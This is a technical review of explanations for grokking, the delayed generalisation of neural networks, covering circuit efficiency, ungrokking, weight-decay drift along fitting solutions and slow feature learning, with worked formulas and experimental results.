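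A circuit that implements the rule gets every new sum right, so it doesn't need larger weights as the training set grows. A lookup table gets almost no new sums right, so it needs larger weights for nearly every sum added. With only a handful of examples, the lookup table should need smaller weights than the rule, but as examples are added it eventually needs larger ones. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two need weights of equal size. Weight decay favours memorising below that size and the generalising circuit above it, where grokking can occur.

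A simple case makes the crossing explicit. Let D be the number of training examples, and suppose that each one adds the same amount c to the lookup table's squared norm, while the rule needs a fixed amount R. The costs are equal when

cD = R, or D = R/c

In the proportional version of the two-circuit model, the ratio of G to M equals the training set size, D, divided by the critical size. A training set four times the critical size therefore gives a ratio of 4 to 1.

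Real memorising may be less regular than this. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks learning random labels need to see each example fewer times as the dataset grows, even if the images are random pixels. Those experiments measure training time, not weight norm, but they suggest that a network doesn't store each example separately. The argument for a critical size only requires the total norm needed for memorising to keep rising until it exceeds the norm needed for the rule. If a task has few possible inputs, memorising all of them might still take less norm than the rule.

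Mathematical work supports the claim that the rule is the efficient solution when data is plentiful. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) analyses networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. It proves that the solution to the full addition table with the widest margin for its norm uses a single frequency in each unit, as the rotation circuit largely does. The network needs at least 4(P − 1) hidden units, or 448 for P = 113. The proof covers every possible solution, including lookup tables, but it assumes training on the full table, so it doesn't give the critical size.

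Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a related result for networks trained on part of the table. If a two-layer network of the same type fits the training data perfectly and its largest weight stays below a bound, it generalises well from a limited number of examples. With enough data, therefore, no such network can memorise using only small weights. The theorem supports the reasoning of Varma and colleagues but does not prove their version of it, because it bounds the largest weight, whereas weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights.

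### Measuring the cost of each solution

To measure efficiency in real networks, Varma and colleagues needed some that only memorised and some that only generalised. For the memorising networks, they trained one-layer transformers for P = 113 on random labels, which can only be memorised. For the generalising networks, they trained on large parts of the real table and kept the runs in which the cosine patterns of the rotation circuit accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. In both groups they varied the random seed, weight decay strength and dataset size.

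The results matched the prediction. Memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit when they had more examples to store, while generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. However, results varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. The team suggests that many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, for example by using different key frequencies, and that the starting weights determine which one training finds.

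Tests with random labels may overstate how much a network must store to memorise real sums. Since a + b equals b + a, a lookup table for addition can use one entry for two cells, but ordinary random labels require a separate entry for each. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, avoided this problem in their memorisation tests by giving both orders of each pair the same random label.

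The weight norm usually decreases between memorisation and generalisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a sweep of 356 runs, of which 297 grokked, with a median norm at generalisation of 0.42 times the norm at memorisation. But any explanation based on weight decay would predict a falling norm, so the decrease offers little support for this one in particular.

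One run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail was more complicated than a transfer from one circuit to the other. The network had perfect training accuracy by step 200, when its norm peaked. From then until about step 1,500, the logits from both circuits grew while the norm fell, so the network was becoming more efficient, perhaps by losing weights that neither circuit needed. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. The method for separating the logits tends to attribute some of the lookup table's output to the rotation circuit, so the timing is approximate.

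### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict an effect that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. If a network has learned the rule and training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, the lookup table needs smaller weights than the rule. The network should then return to memorising, even though the rule still gives the right answer to every remaining example.

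Networks were trained on the full table of sums until they generalised perfectly, then trained further on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten seeds at each size. On small subsets, accuracy on the sums left out collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Final test accuracy rose sharply from near zero to near perfect as subset size increased.

The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where this change happened. The theory predicts this, because stronger decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor and so can't change which penalty is smaller. On nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, many networks also lost accuracy on reduced data, and in most of them the transition point didn't depend on weight decay.

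Neural networks often lose an ability when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Here the team only removed examples, which makes the result harder to dismiss as ordinary forgetting. The result is also hard to explain if weight decay merely helps a slow search to finish. Prieto and colleagues, for instance, argue that the main roles of weight decay are to prevent rounding errors and to stop the network from scaling up its logits. Neither role explains why a network that already has the rule would lose it.

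The same experiments show a weakness in the idea of a single critical size. Networks that started from the rule still had a test accuracy of about 70 per cent after further training on 800 to 1,000 sums. A network that started from random weights reached a similar accuracy with about 2,000. If the outcome depended only on the relative size of the weights the two circuits need, the starting point wouldn't matter. On small datasets, networks that started from the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

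### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits need weights of about the same size. Training might then settle on one of them, or on a mixture that gives the right answer to only some of the hidden sums. Varma and colleagues call a late rise to partial accuracy semi-grokking. Under their theory it is possible but not certain. In the two-circuit model, a mixture is stable only if κ is less than 2. A transformer passes its input through several weight matrices in turn, which would suggest a higher κ, although the comparison with a plain MLP is loose.

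They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end, and one of them settled at a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

In a run on 1,532 sums, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The team suspects that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to form. If so, some of the partial results are also temporary, and the 6 runs may not have reached their end points. The team couldn't explain why accuracy repeatedly spiked in the run that settled at 83 per cent, or why test loss rose again late in the run on 1,532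 sums.

Researchers who train only briefly may overestimate the smallest dataset that allows generalisation, because they can't distinguish a dataset that is too small from one that needs longer training. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 20 per cent of the table, about 2,550 sums. The network in the run just described generalised fully from far fewer sums, but took 18 million epochs.

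Huang and colleagues also found partial generalisation, and extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They varied the width of a one-layer transformer from 32 to 64 and the training set from 2,000 to 4,000 sums, with 11 seeds for each combination. The widest networks approached perfect accuracy with 3,000 sums, while the narrowest needed 4,000. In every case, accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 sums. The accuracies are averages, so some of the intermediate values could come from combining successful and failed runs, but the team also shows a single run that reached partial accuracy late.

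They took the effect of width from experiments, since the efficiency argument doesn't predict it. Networks of width 8 couldn't memorise 3,000 sums. Some memorised part of the training set and then began to generalise, while their accuracy on the training sums also rose. Their norm usually grew as this happened. These networks could lower the cross-entropy further only by learning the rule, so training favoured the rule whether or not it saved norm. When the team mixed addition with a task that could only be memorised, the network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on addition.

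### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, saw a similar competition in a different task, sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. The team trained a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, using weight decay, on five seeds.

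At intervals, they deleted the units with the smallest incoming weights one by one until the network's predictions changed. Before test accuracy jumped, the predictions depended on much of the hidden layer. Afterwards, they depended on six units in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight units are enough to give each combination of the three relevant inputs its own unit, and the team also found a way to compute the answer with six.

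The weights of these few units were no larger than average until shortly before the jump. They then grew rapidly while the rest of the hidden layer shrank, and the small group came to reproduce the full network's answers on its own. The theory of circuit efficiency predicts this kind of transfer, in which norm moves from a solution that needs larger weights to one that needs smaller weights. Merrill and colleagues didn't intervene on the units' weights, though, so their claim that the growth caused the jump rests on the timing. They also describe a four-unit solution to the task that none of their networks learned. That doesn't contradict the theory, because a circuit with fewer units can still have a larger norm.

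The two circuits are harder to separate in modular addition. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on sums modulo 113 after replacing some of the training answers with wrong ones. A network can fit wrong answers only by memorising them, so both solutions have to remain. Even with 80 per cent of the answers wrong, keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit gave almost perfect accuracy on unseen sums, so the network had learned the rule even though the memorised errors obscured it.

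Under stronger weight decay, only larger networks could fit the wrong answers. Networks that failed to fit them often gave the true answer instead, as expected if memorising exceptions takes larger weights than learning the rule. But when Liu and Lu tried to sort whole units into a generalising group and a memorising group, they recovered less of the rule than they did by filtering frequencies. Individual units contributed to both solutions. The two-circuit model's assumption that each solution has its own separate weight norm therefore fits sparse parity better than modular addition.

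### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments test whether the weight norm has to fall before a network can generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained an MLP on addition modulo 59. When they let it train freely, it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. In other runs, they waited until the network had memorised its data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

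The networks generalised at every norm tested, but took longer at higher norms. The median time to generalise was 1,492 steps at a norm of 46.4, 4,077 at 54.6, 13,426 at 62.8 and about 28,000 at 71.0. A few runs at the highest norm hadn't generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps. In a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect.

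These results rule out the idea that the norm must first fall to a particular value, but the circuit-efficiency theory doesn't depend on it. With the total norm fixed, the network still reaches a lower cross-entropy by using a circuit that produces larger logits from the same norm. The theory doesn't predict how the delay should grow with the norm. In these runs, the delay grew roughly exponentially until the norm was about 25 per cent above its natural value.

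*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that smaller weights could also help because each update then changes the network by a larger proportion. On that view, weight decay acts like a higher learning rate and doesn't need to favour either circuit. Measurements by Truong and colleagues suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, while raising the norm by only 53 per cent lengthened it by a factor of 19.

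*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) had already made a related objection. When the subnetwork that remains important after generalisation was reset to its starting weights and retrained, it generalised much sooner than full networks with the same starting norm, so the norm alone doesn't set the timing. But choosing the right connections in advance gives the generalising circuit a head start, and the plateau also disappeared in the simulation of Varma and colleagues when the generalising circuit was no longer slow.

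A more direct check uses a task in which the solution with the smallest norm does not generalise. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) includes such a task, recovering a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Ordinary weight decay shrank the entries without making more of them zero, and the model didn't generalise. A penalty on absolute size, which favours zeros, produced late generalisation if it was strong enough relative to the amount of training. This agrees with the reasoning behind circuit efficiency, since the proof in the appendix of Varma and colleagues covers other penalties as well as the squared norm. It also means that weight decay helps only when the generalising solution has the smaller norm.

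In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue that their results refute explanations based on weight decay. They trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on arithmetic modulo 107, a method called distillation. The second network generalised from 20 per cent of its table without weight decay, while its weight norm rose. Without distillation, networks failed to generalise from that much data within 30,000 steps.

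This confirms that weight decay isn't necessary for generalisation. It is weaker evidence about the critical dataset size, because 20 per cent of the table is about 2,290 sums, more than Varma and colleagues used in their semi-grokking runs. The ordinary networks may have needed far more than 30,000 steps. The first network's probabilities also contain information about the rule that is missing from the plain answers, so the second network wasn't solving the same problem.

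Other work concerns how quickly circuits form. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. For each size, they measured how long one network took to generalise and how long another took to memorise an equivalent set of random labels. Small networks generalised sooner than they could memorise and showed no plateau, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the data. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal, although with a consistent offset.

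Song and Ye found that memorising time depended mainly on f, the share of a network's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) epochs

This formula gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when it would fill half. They extrapolated it and a similar formula for generalising time, and predicted that no size of network would consistently grok for primes above about 168, because generalising would always be faster than memorising. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a plateau in all ten runs. These results support the claim that grokking requires memorising to be faster than generalising, but they don't test efficiency. The measured time to generalise may also include some memorising, since both can happen in the same run.

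### Gaps in the theory

Varma and colleagues regard the reliance on weight decay as the main limitation of their explanation, because some networks grok without it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists cases in which the norm even rose as the network began to generalise. The norm can rise while a more efficient circuit takes over if the logits grow faster than the norm, but without weight decay something else has to favour efficiency. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect that adds to that of weight decay. Soudry and colleagues proved that it has an effect of this kind on linear classifiers, whose weights slowly turn towards the widest margin. An additional effect would explain why generalisation usually takes longer with less weight decay but doesn't always disappear without it, though the experiments on circuit efficiency did not measure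 one.

The theory also assumes that the generalising circuit forms slowly. It explains why the model comes to rely on that circuit once it exists, but not why the circuit takes thousands of steps to form, or why the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks.

Finally, the theory assumes that solutions are either inefficient lookup tables that are learned quickly or efficient rules that are learned slowly. Even in small networks this is only approximately true. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy was above chance before it grokked, matching the share of held-out sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy stayed near zero. The network trained on addition had thus learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter while it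 was still mostly memorising.

A task such as predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. Varma and colleagues expect the circuits involved to have a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. They attribute the sudden jump in modular addition to the gap between the two groups of solutions, so on their account there is no reason to expect a jump in a task that has many solutions in between.

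## The view that weight decay slowly moves the network among solutions that already fit

Varma and colleagues explain the delay by a competition between two circuits. A second account considers all the weight settings that fit the training data. A network with more weights than its data constrain has infinitely many such settings, and they form a continuous surface along which the weights can change without altering any training answer. Close to this surface, the gradient of the training loss is tiny and pushes the weights back towards the surface, with almost no component along it. Weight decay does have a component along the surface, so it becomes the main force on the weights once the network fits its data. On this view, the plateau is the time the weights take to drift from the first solution that fits to another with a smaller norm.

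A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If training starts at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2, the training error is already zero. But if the true rule is to average the two inputs, the correct output for (1, 0) is 0.5, and the model outputs 3, an error of 2.5.

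The starting weights split into two parts:

(3, −2) = (0.5, 0.5) + 2.5 × (1, −1)

The training output depends only on the sum of the weights, so the gradient changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Weight decay multiplies this difference by (1 − ηλ) at every step. At a learning rate η of 0.001, the difference falls to 1 per cent of its initial value in about 4,600 steps if the decay λ is 1, and in about 46,000 steps if λ is 0.1. The weights end up near (0.5, 0.5), which is the averaging rule.

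Weight decay also shrinks the fitted part slightly, until the gradient balances it. If the loss is half the squared error, each weight settles at 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.476 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.333 for λ = 1. Weaker decay therefore gives a more accurate result, but more slowly, and it separates fitting from generalising more clearly. With λ = 0.1, an error in the sum of the weights would shrink to 1 per cent of its initial size in about 2,200 steps, while the same reduction in their difference would take about 20 times as long.

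Musat trained a very similar model on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of −1 and 1. Within about 10 steps, the model had a low training loss, with weights near (0, 2). Over the next few hundred steps, the weights moved to about (1, 1), and the model could then add any two numbers.

### Starting with large weights

An early version of this account used only the total norm of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured how well a network can do at each norm by rescaling its weights to that norm after every training step. The training loss, plotted against the norm, is L-shaped. It is high at small norms, then flat and close to zero once the norm is large enough for the network to fit the data. The test loss is U-shaped and lowest in a limited band of norms.

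A network that starts above this band quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits but doesn't generalise. Weight decay must then reduce its norm from the starting value w₀ to the value w_c at the bottom of the U, which takes

time ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / λ

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. Halving the decay should therefore double the delay, and starting with small weights should remove it.

Both predictions held when one small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual scale, the network failed to generalise without decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised much sooner with a decay of 1. At half the usual scale, it generalised quickly at all three decay settings.

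Liu and colleagues produced delayed generalisation in tasks that normally don't show it, by enlarging the starting weights and reducing the training set. A network trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, fitted them quickly but improved on new images much later. Another network, which classified film reviews and had starting weights six times the usual size, fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, though without a sharp jump. They also almost eliminated the delay in addition modulo 113 by holding a one-layer transformer's weight norm slightly below its usual starting value.

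Modular addition has a delay even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues observed that the transformer's norm rises while it memorises and later falls below its starting value. To explain the delay, they argue that a network with disordered embeddings needs a larger norm than one with ordered embeddings, so weights of ordinary size are already too large for the ordered solution. Digit images need little reordering, because even a mediocre internal representation gives about 95 per cent accuracy.

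They also tested whether the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the decay. This held in the transformer over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some random seeds were consistently slower than others. On the digits, with starting weights nine times the usual size, it held only for decays between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay disrupted training. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because gradient descent itself has some tendency towards solutions that generalise. This was clearer in a network that predicted a property of molecules, where the test loss dropped late even without weight decay.

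A more basic objection is that many networks can give the same answers at any norm, because scaling all their weights only scales the logits, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. A special band of norms therefore can't explain good test accuracy on its own. The explanation also has to cover how the direction of the weights changes as they shrink.

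### What the theorems establish

Boursier and colleagues prove a general version of the two-weight example. They treat training as a continuous flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and let the decay λ tend to zero. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the path they would take without decay, which leads to the surface of fitting solutions. Over times of order 1/λ, the weights move along this surface in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest. They approach points where no small move along the surface would reduce the norm, though these points need not have the smallest norm on the whole surface.

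The theorem requires a smooth loss and a smooth surface with no saddle points, and the loss must rise steeply enough on either side of that surface. It also requires the path that training takes without weight decay to stay bounded. This condition excludes most of the transformers that learned modular addition, because their weights would grow without bound under cross-entropy if there were no decay.

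An experiment in the same paper shows the slow phase. A model had to reconstruct a 20-by-20 table from half of its entries. The table was a sum of three simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers, but the model could use up to ten. It soon fitted the visible entries with many large patterns but got the hidden entries wrong. Weight decay then removed all but three patterns, and these matched the true ones.

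Musat proves that when squared-error training starts from a perfect fit, a sufficiently weak decay keeps the weights as close as desired to the surface of solutions that fit the data perfectly. The theorems also show that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to this surface as the weights approach it. Musat then trained small networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the surface that reduces the norm fastest. The two directions matched best during the late improvement in test loss. The theorems do not cover these networks, because their units output zero for negative inputs and are not smooth.

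Musat derived a formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network would move during this drift if the second layer always adjusted immediately to its best values. Simulating training with that formula reproduced both the delay and the circular embeddings of the rotation circuit. Fitting the data at a small norm was therefore enough to produce the circles, whereas Varma and colleagues had built a generalising circuit into their simulation by hand.

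Neither set of theorems explains why the improvement is often abrupt. Lyu and colleagues address this for smooth networks in which scaling the weights scales the output. Training starts from a fixed set of weights multiplied by a large number α, arranged so that the first outputs are zero, and uses a small decay. When the weights are this large, a minute change in their direction alters the outputs enough to fit the data. The network fits quickly with almost its original direction and behaves like a linear model on features fixed at the start, known as a kernel predictor. Meanwhile decay shrinks the scale of the weights as αe^(−λt). Once the scale has fallen to about 1, minute changes of direction no longer suffice to fit the data, and the direction has to change substantially. This happens at

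time ≈ (ln α) / λ

For large enough α, the switch is very sharp. At 99 per cent of the switching time, the network still makes the same predictions as the kernel predictor. Before 101 per cent, it reaches weights that meet the first-order conditions for the smallest norm in regression, or for the widest margin in classification. The best solution always meets these conditions, but others may too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the network finds the best one.

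Lyu and colleagues illustrated the switch by training a model on 5 per cent of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The model fitted those entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. According to the theory, the model fills every hidden entry with zero in the early phase. With their settings (α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001), the formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps rather than a million, so for finite weights it gives only a rough scale for the delay.

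The role of weight decay remains in dispute. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, delayed generalisation can't occur in regression without weight decay. The molecule experiment in *Omnigrok* appears to be a counterexample, since it was a regression task trained on squared error with zero weight decay.

### Predicting the length of the delay

A full proof of grokking has to show that a model fits the training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then does well on it. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves all three for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty on the weights. The model has one trainable weight for each of m fixed features and learns from n examples, with m much larger than n. As in the two-weight example, the data constrain one part of the weights and leave the rest free.

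The simplest case is a target that is always zero. After t steps of gradient descent,

training error ≤ A × (1 − ηs/n − ηλ)^(2t)

test error ≥ B × (1 − ηλ)^(2t)

with high probability. A and B depend on the features and the starting weights. The number s measures how firmly the data fix the weights in the least constrained of the directions that they constrain at all. Making λ very small hardly affects the first bound, but it makes the second fall as slowly as one likes. The gap between fitting and generalising can therefore be arbitrarily long, and it grows in proportion to 1/λ.

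The general theorem covers any target that is a weighted sum of the features. It assumes bounded features, small enough weight decay, many more features than examples, and enough examples relative to the size of the target's weights. The starting weights must also be large compared with the target's. Making the starting weights larger lengthens the delay, but only logarithmically.

Xu and colleagues checked how the timing depends on each setting, using 100 examples and 1,000 features. At a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001, their bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. With a tenth of the decay, the minimum rises to 120,000 steps. The measured times followed the predicted pattern. However, the targets had an average squared size of only about 0.001, so a model that always output zero would also have had an error below 0.01. The runs confirm how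 fast decay erases random starting weights, but they are weak evidence about learning a rule. The same applies to their test on two-layer networks with both layers trained, where the target was always zero.

The formulas so far ignore momentum, a common technique that carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the linear case with momentum exactly. If an L2 penalty in the loss supplies the decay, the number of steps is proportional to

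(1 − β) / (ηλ)

when the decay is weak. Momentum accumulates the pull of the penalty, because each step adds to what remains of earlier ones and 1 + β + β² + … equals 1/(1 − β). Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly and gets no such boost, so there the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ). In the two-weight example with η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and the usual β of 0.9, the penalty would need about 4,600 steps, and decoupled decay 46,000.

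Kim also distinguishes weight changes that leave the training outputs alone but alter the outputs on new inputs, like the change along (1, −1), from changes that alter no outputs at all. If the two-weight model had a third weight whose input was always zero, decay would shrink that weight and reduce the norm without affecting test error. The total norm is therefore an imprecise measure of progress during the plateau.

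Kim tested the formula on a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 sums, with an L2 penalty and starting weights five times the usual size. The network fitted its data after about 400 steps and reached 90 per cent test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim also tried 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. In the runs that reached 90 per cent, the time taken was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All the runs used the same random start and training set.

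Other measurements fitted the linear theory less well. The test loss approached its final value 25 per cent more slowly than predicted. At step 2,000, Kim had identified the directions that affected only unseen sums, and the weights shrank along these several times more slowly than the test loss fell. The relevant directions had changed during training, as they would if the network was learning new features. The linear theory assumes they stay fixed, and it also doesn't explain the sudden jump in accuracy.

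For AdamW, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, offer a law with two constants measured from actual runs:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the squared norm when the network has just fitted its data, and V* is the squared norm at which it generalises. The factor κ corrects for Adam's updates, which partly counteract the decay. In one-layer transformers κ was about a quarter, so the norm shrank about four times more slowly than it would have under decay alone. In the main setting, with V_mem near 11,900, V* near 2,500, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the law gives about 3,100 steps. Without the correction it would give fewer than 800.

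They measured both constants at this single setting, for addition modulo 97, and used them to predict the delays in 26 further runs with other learning rates and decays. These delays varied 41-fold, and the predictions were off by 17.7 per cent on average. That is close to the best possible, since runs with identical settings differ by about 20 per cent. Including MLPs raised the average error only to 18.0 per cent, and including other moduli raised it to 23.3 per cent over 46 runs. For the smallest modulus, 53, the error was 67 per cent, apparently because V* depends on the task.

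The law requires V_mem, so it can be applied only after a network has fitted its data. A new design also needs its own value of κ, which was 0.37 in one two-layer transformer and about 0.18 in another. Much of the law's success probably comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). In a separate regression, the ratio between the norm at memorisation and the final norm explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

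Truong and colleagues also intervened just after memorisation. They froze the norm in three runs and switched off weight decay in another three. None of these six runs generalised, while all three untouched networks did. The direction of the weights turned by only about 12 degrees in the six failed runs, compared with about 47 degrees in the untouched networks when they generalised. According to the law, shrinking all the weights by a tenth should have shortened the delay, but it made no clear difference in three runs.

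The frozen runs seem to conflict with *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, in which MLPs generalised at every imposed norm, though much later at higher norms. The frozen transformers stayed at more than twice the norm at which they would normally generalise, so they may have needed far longer training to generalise.

### When the smaller solution is the wrong one

These theorems describe where the weights go, but whether the test error improves depends on the task. Boursier and colleagues state that their result doesn't by itself imply any improvement. In the two-weight example, decay leads to the averaging rule because that rule has the smallest norm of all the settings that fit. If the true rule were three times the first input minus twice the second, the same run would start at the right rule and drift to a wrong one while the training error stayed small.

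Lyu and colleagues used one type of simple classifier on two tasks, and late in training its test accuracy rose on one and fell on the other. This classifier tends towards solutions that spread their weight over many inputs early in training, and towards solutions that use few inputs later. In the first task, the answer depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs. The model quickly fitted 256 examples but failed on new ones, and reached 100 per cent test accuracy much later. In the second task, the two classes lay far apart along a direction that involved all the inputs. The model soon had perfect accuracy on both training and test data, but with longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing, a drop they call misgrokking.

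The ridge regression proof avoids this outcome by assuming that there are enough examples for the size of the target's weights and that the model can represent the target exactly. Xu and colleagues warn that when the model can't represent the target exactly, a very small decay may prevent generalisation altogether. In Kim's solution, too, training approaches the end point that the penalty selects, and the test error can dip below its final level and then rise again.

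The geometric account therefore needs a separate reason why the solution that generalises should have a small norm. Circuit efficiency provides one for modular addition, and the two accounts are then consistent on ungrokking. Removing training examples removes constraints, which can open a path to memorising solutions with a smaller norm than the solution that generalises.

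## The view that slow feature learning causes the delay and weight decay is optional

Kumar and colleagues trained networks that generalise late without weight decay, and whose parameter norm rises as they do so. If weight decay is what moves a network along the surface of solutions that fit the data, these networks should have stayed near the first solution they found. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to slow feature learning, in which the network's initial representations suit the task badly and change only after it has fitted the data.

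One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent on the squared error. It trained on 90 per cent of the table, which left only 53 of the 529 sums for testing, whereas Nanda's transformers trained on 30 per cent of a larger table. The modulo 23 run is good evidence that late generalisation doesn't always need weight decay, but it provides little evidence about networks with scarce data.

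### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the network's output on an input x is almost a linear function of them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how much the output on x would change if each weight rose slightly. These sensitivities act as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the sensitivities themselves, which is feature learning.

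Kumar and colleagues control the regime by subtracting the network's initial output and multiplying the result by a number α. A large α lets a network fit its data before its features have changed much. Suppose a model with one weight, w, has output α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1 and has a target of 1. The sensitivity of the output to the weight is 2αw. If α is 100, the model fits the target at w = 1.005, and its sensitivity has changed by half a per cent. If α is 0.1, the weight has to reach 3.32, and the sensitivity more than triples.

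Large starting weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer network, doubling every starting weight affects feature learning about as much as quadrupling α. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, lists other ways to leave the lazy regime, such as larger targets and smaller inputs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the large starting weights in *Omnigrok* delayed generalisation by making training lazy. As evidence, they removed the delay on that study's handwritten-digit task by lowering α without changing the starting norm.

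The main example is a regression task where the target is half the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against roughly 100. If the training set is between these sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features. The network first fitted the examples with linear terms, which the target doesn't contain, so its test error rose. After one to two thousand epochs, the hidden weights turned towards the relevant combination of inputs and the test error fell. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it far enough removed the delay.

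The delay also depends on how well the initial features suit the task. The neural tangent kernel is a table that measures, for every pair of inputs, how much training on one changes the output on the other. A lazy network learns the kernel's leading patterns fastest. Kumar and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and used different patterns of the initial kernel as labels. The network learned the leading pattern without a delay, generalised late on the 70th and failed to generalise on the 100th.

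Their account therefore requires poorly suited initial features, a lazy start, and enough data for the network to generalise eventually but not at once. They don't derive how long the delay should last.

### One useful feature among many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, calculate the delay for a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1. One input equals s × y, where s is small, so this input determines the label but is weak. The other d inputs are random noise of ordinary size. The model multiplies the useful input by the product of two weights, u and v, and each noise input by a single weight.

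Let θ = s × u × v, the useful input's contribution to the correct answer. A model that relies entirely on this input has θ = 1. With n training examples and fewer noise inputs than examples, the noise weights adjust quickly to fit whatever the useful input leaves unexplained. Because they can match most of the labels by chance, they remove all but a fraction r = 1 − d/n of the squared error. The remaining error then drives the growth of θ:

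dθ/dt ≈ 2sr × θ × (1 − θ − λ/(sr))

Here λ is the strength of an L2 penalty, and one unit of time is 1/η steps. Growth is slow because the useful input is weak (small s), the noise has already absorbed most of the error (small r), and a product of two small weights grows slowly at first (small θ).

One of their settings has 400 examples, 360 noise inputs (so r = 0.1) and s = 0.01. Suppose θ starts at 0.1. Once the noise weights have settled, the model gets almost every training label right but only about 51 per cent of new ones. The formulas then give these results.

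| Weight decay λ | Time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy | Final θ | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 2,540 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
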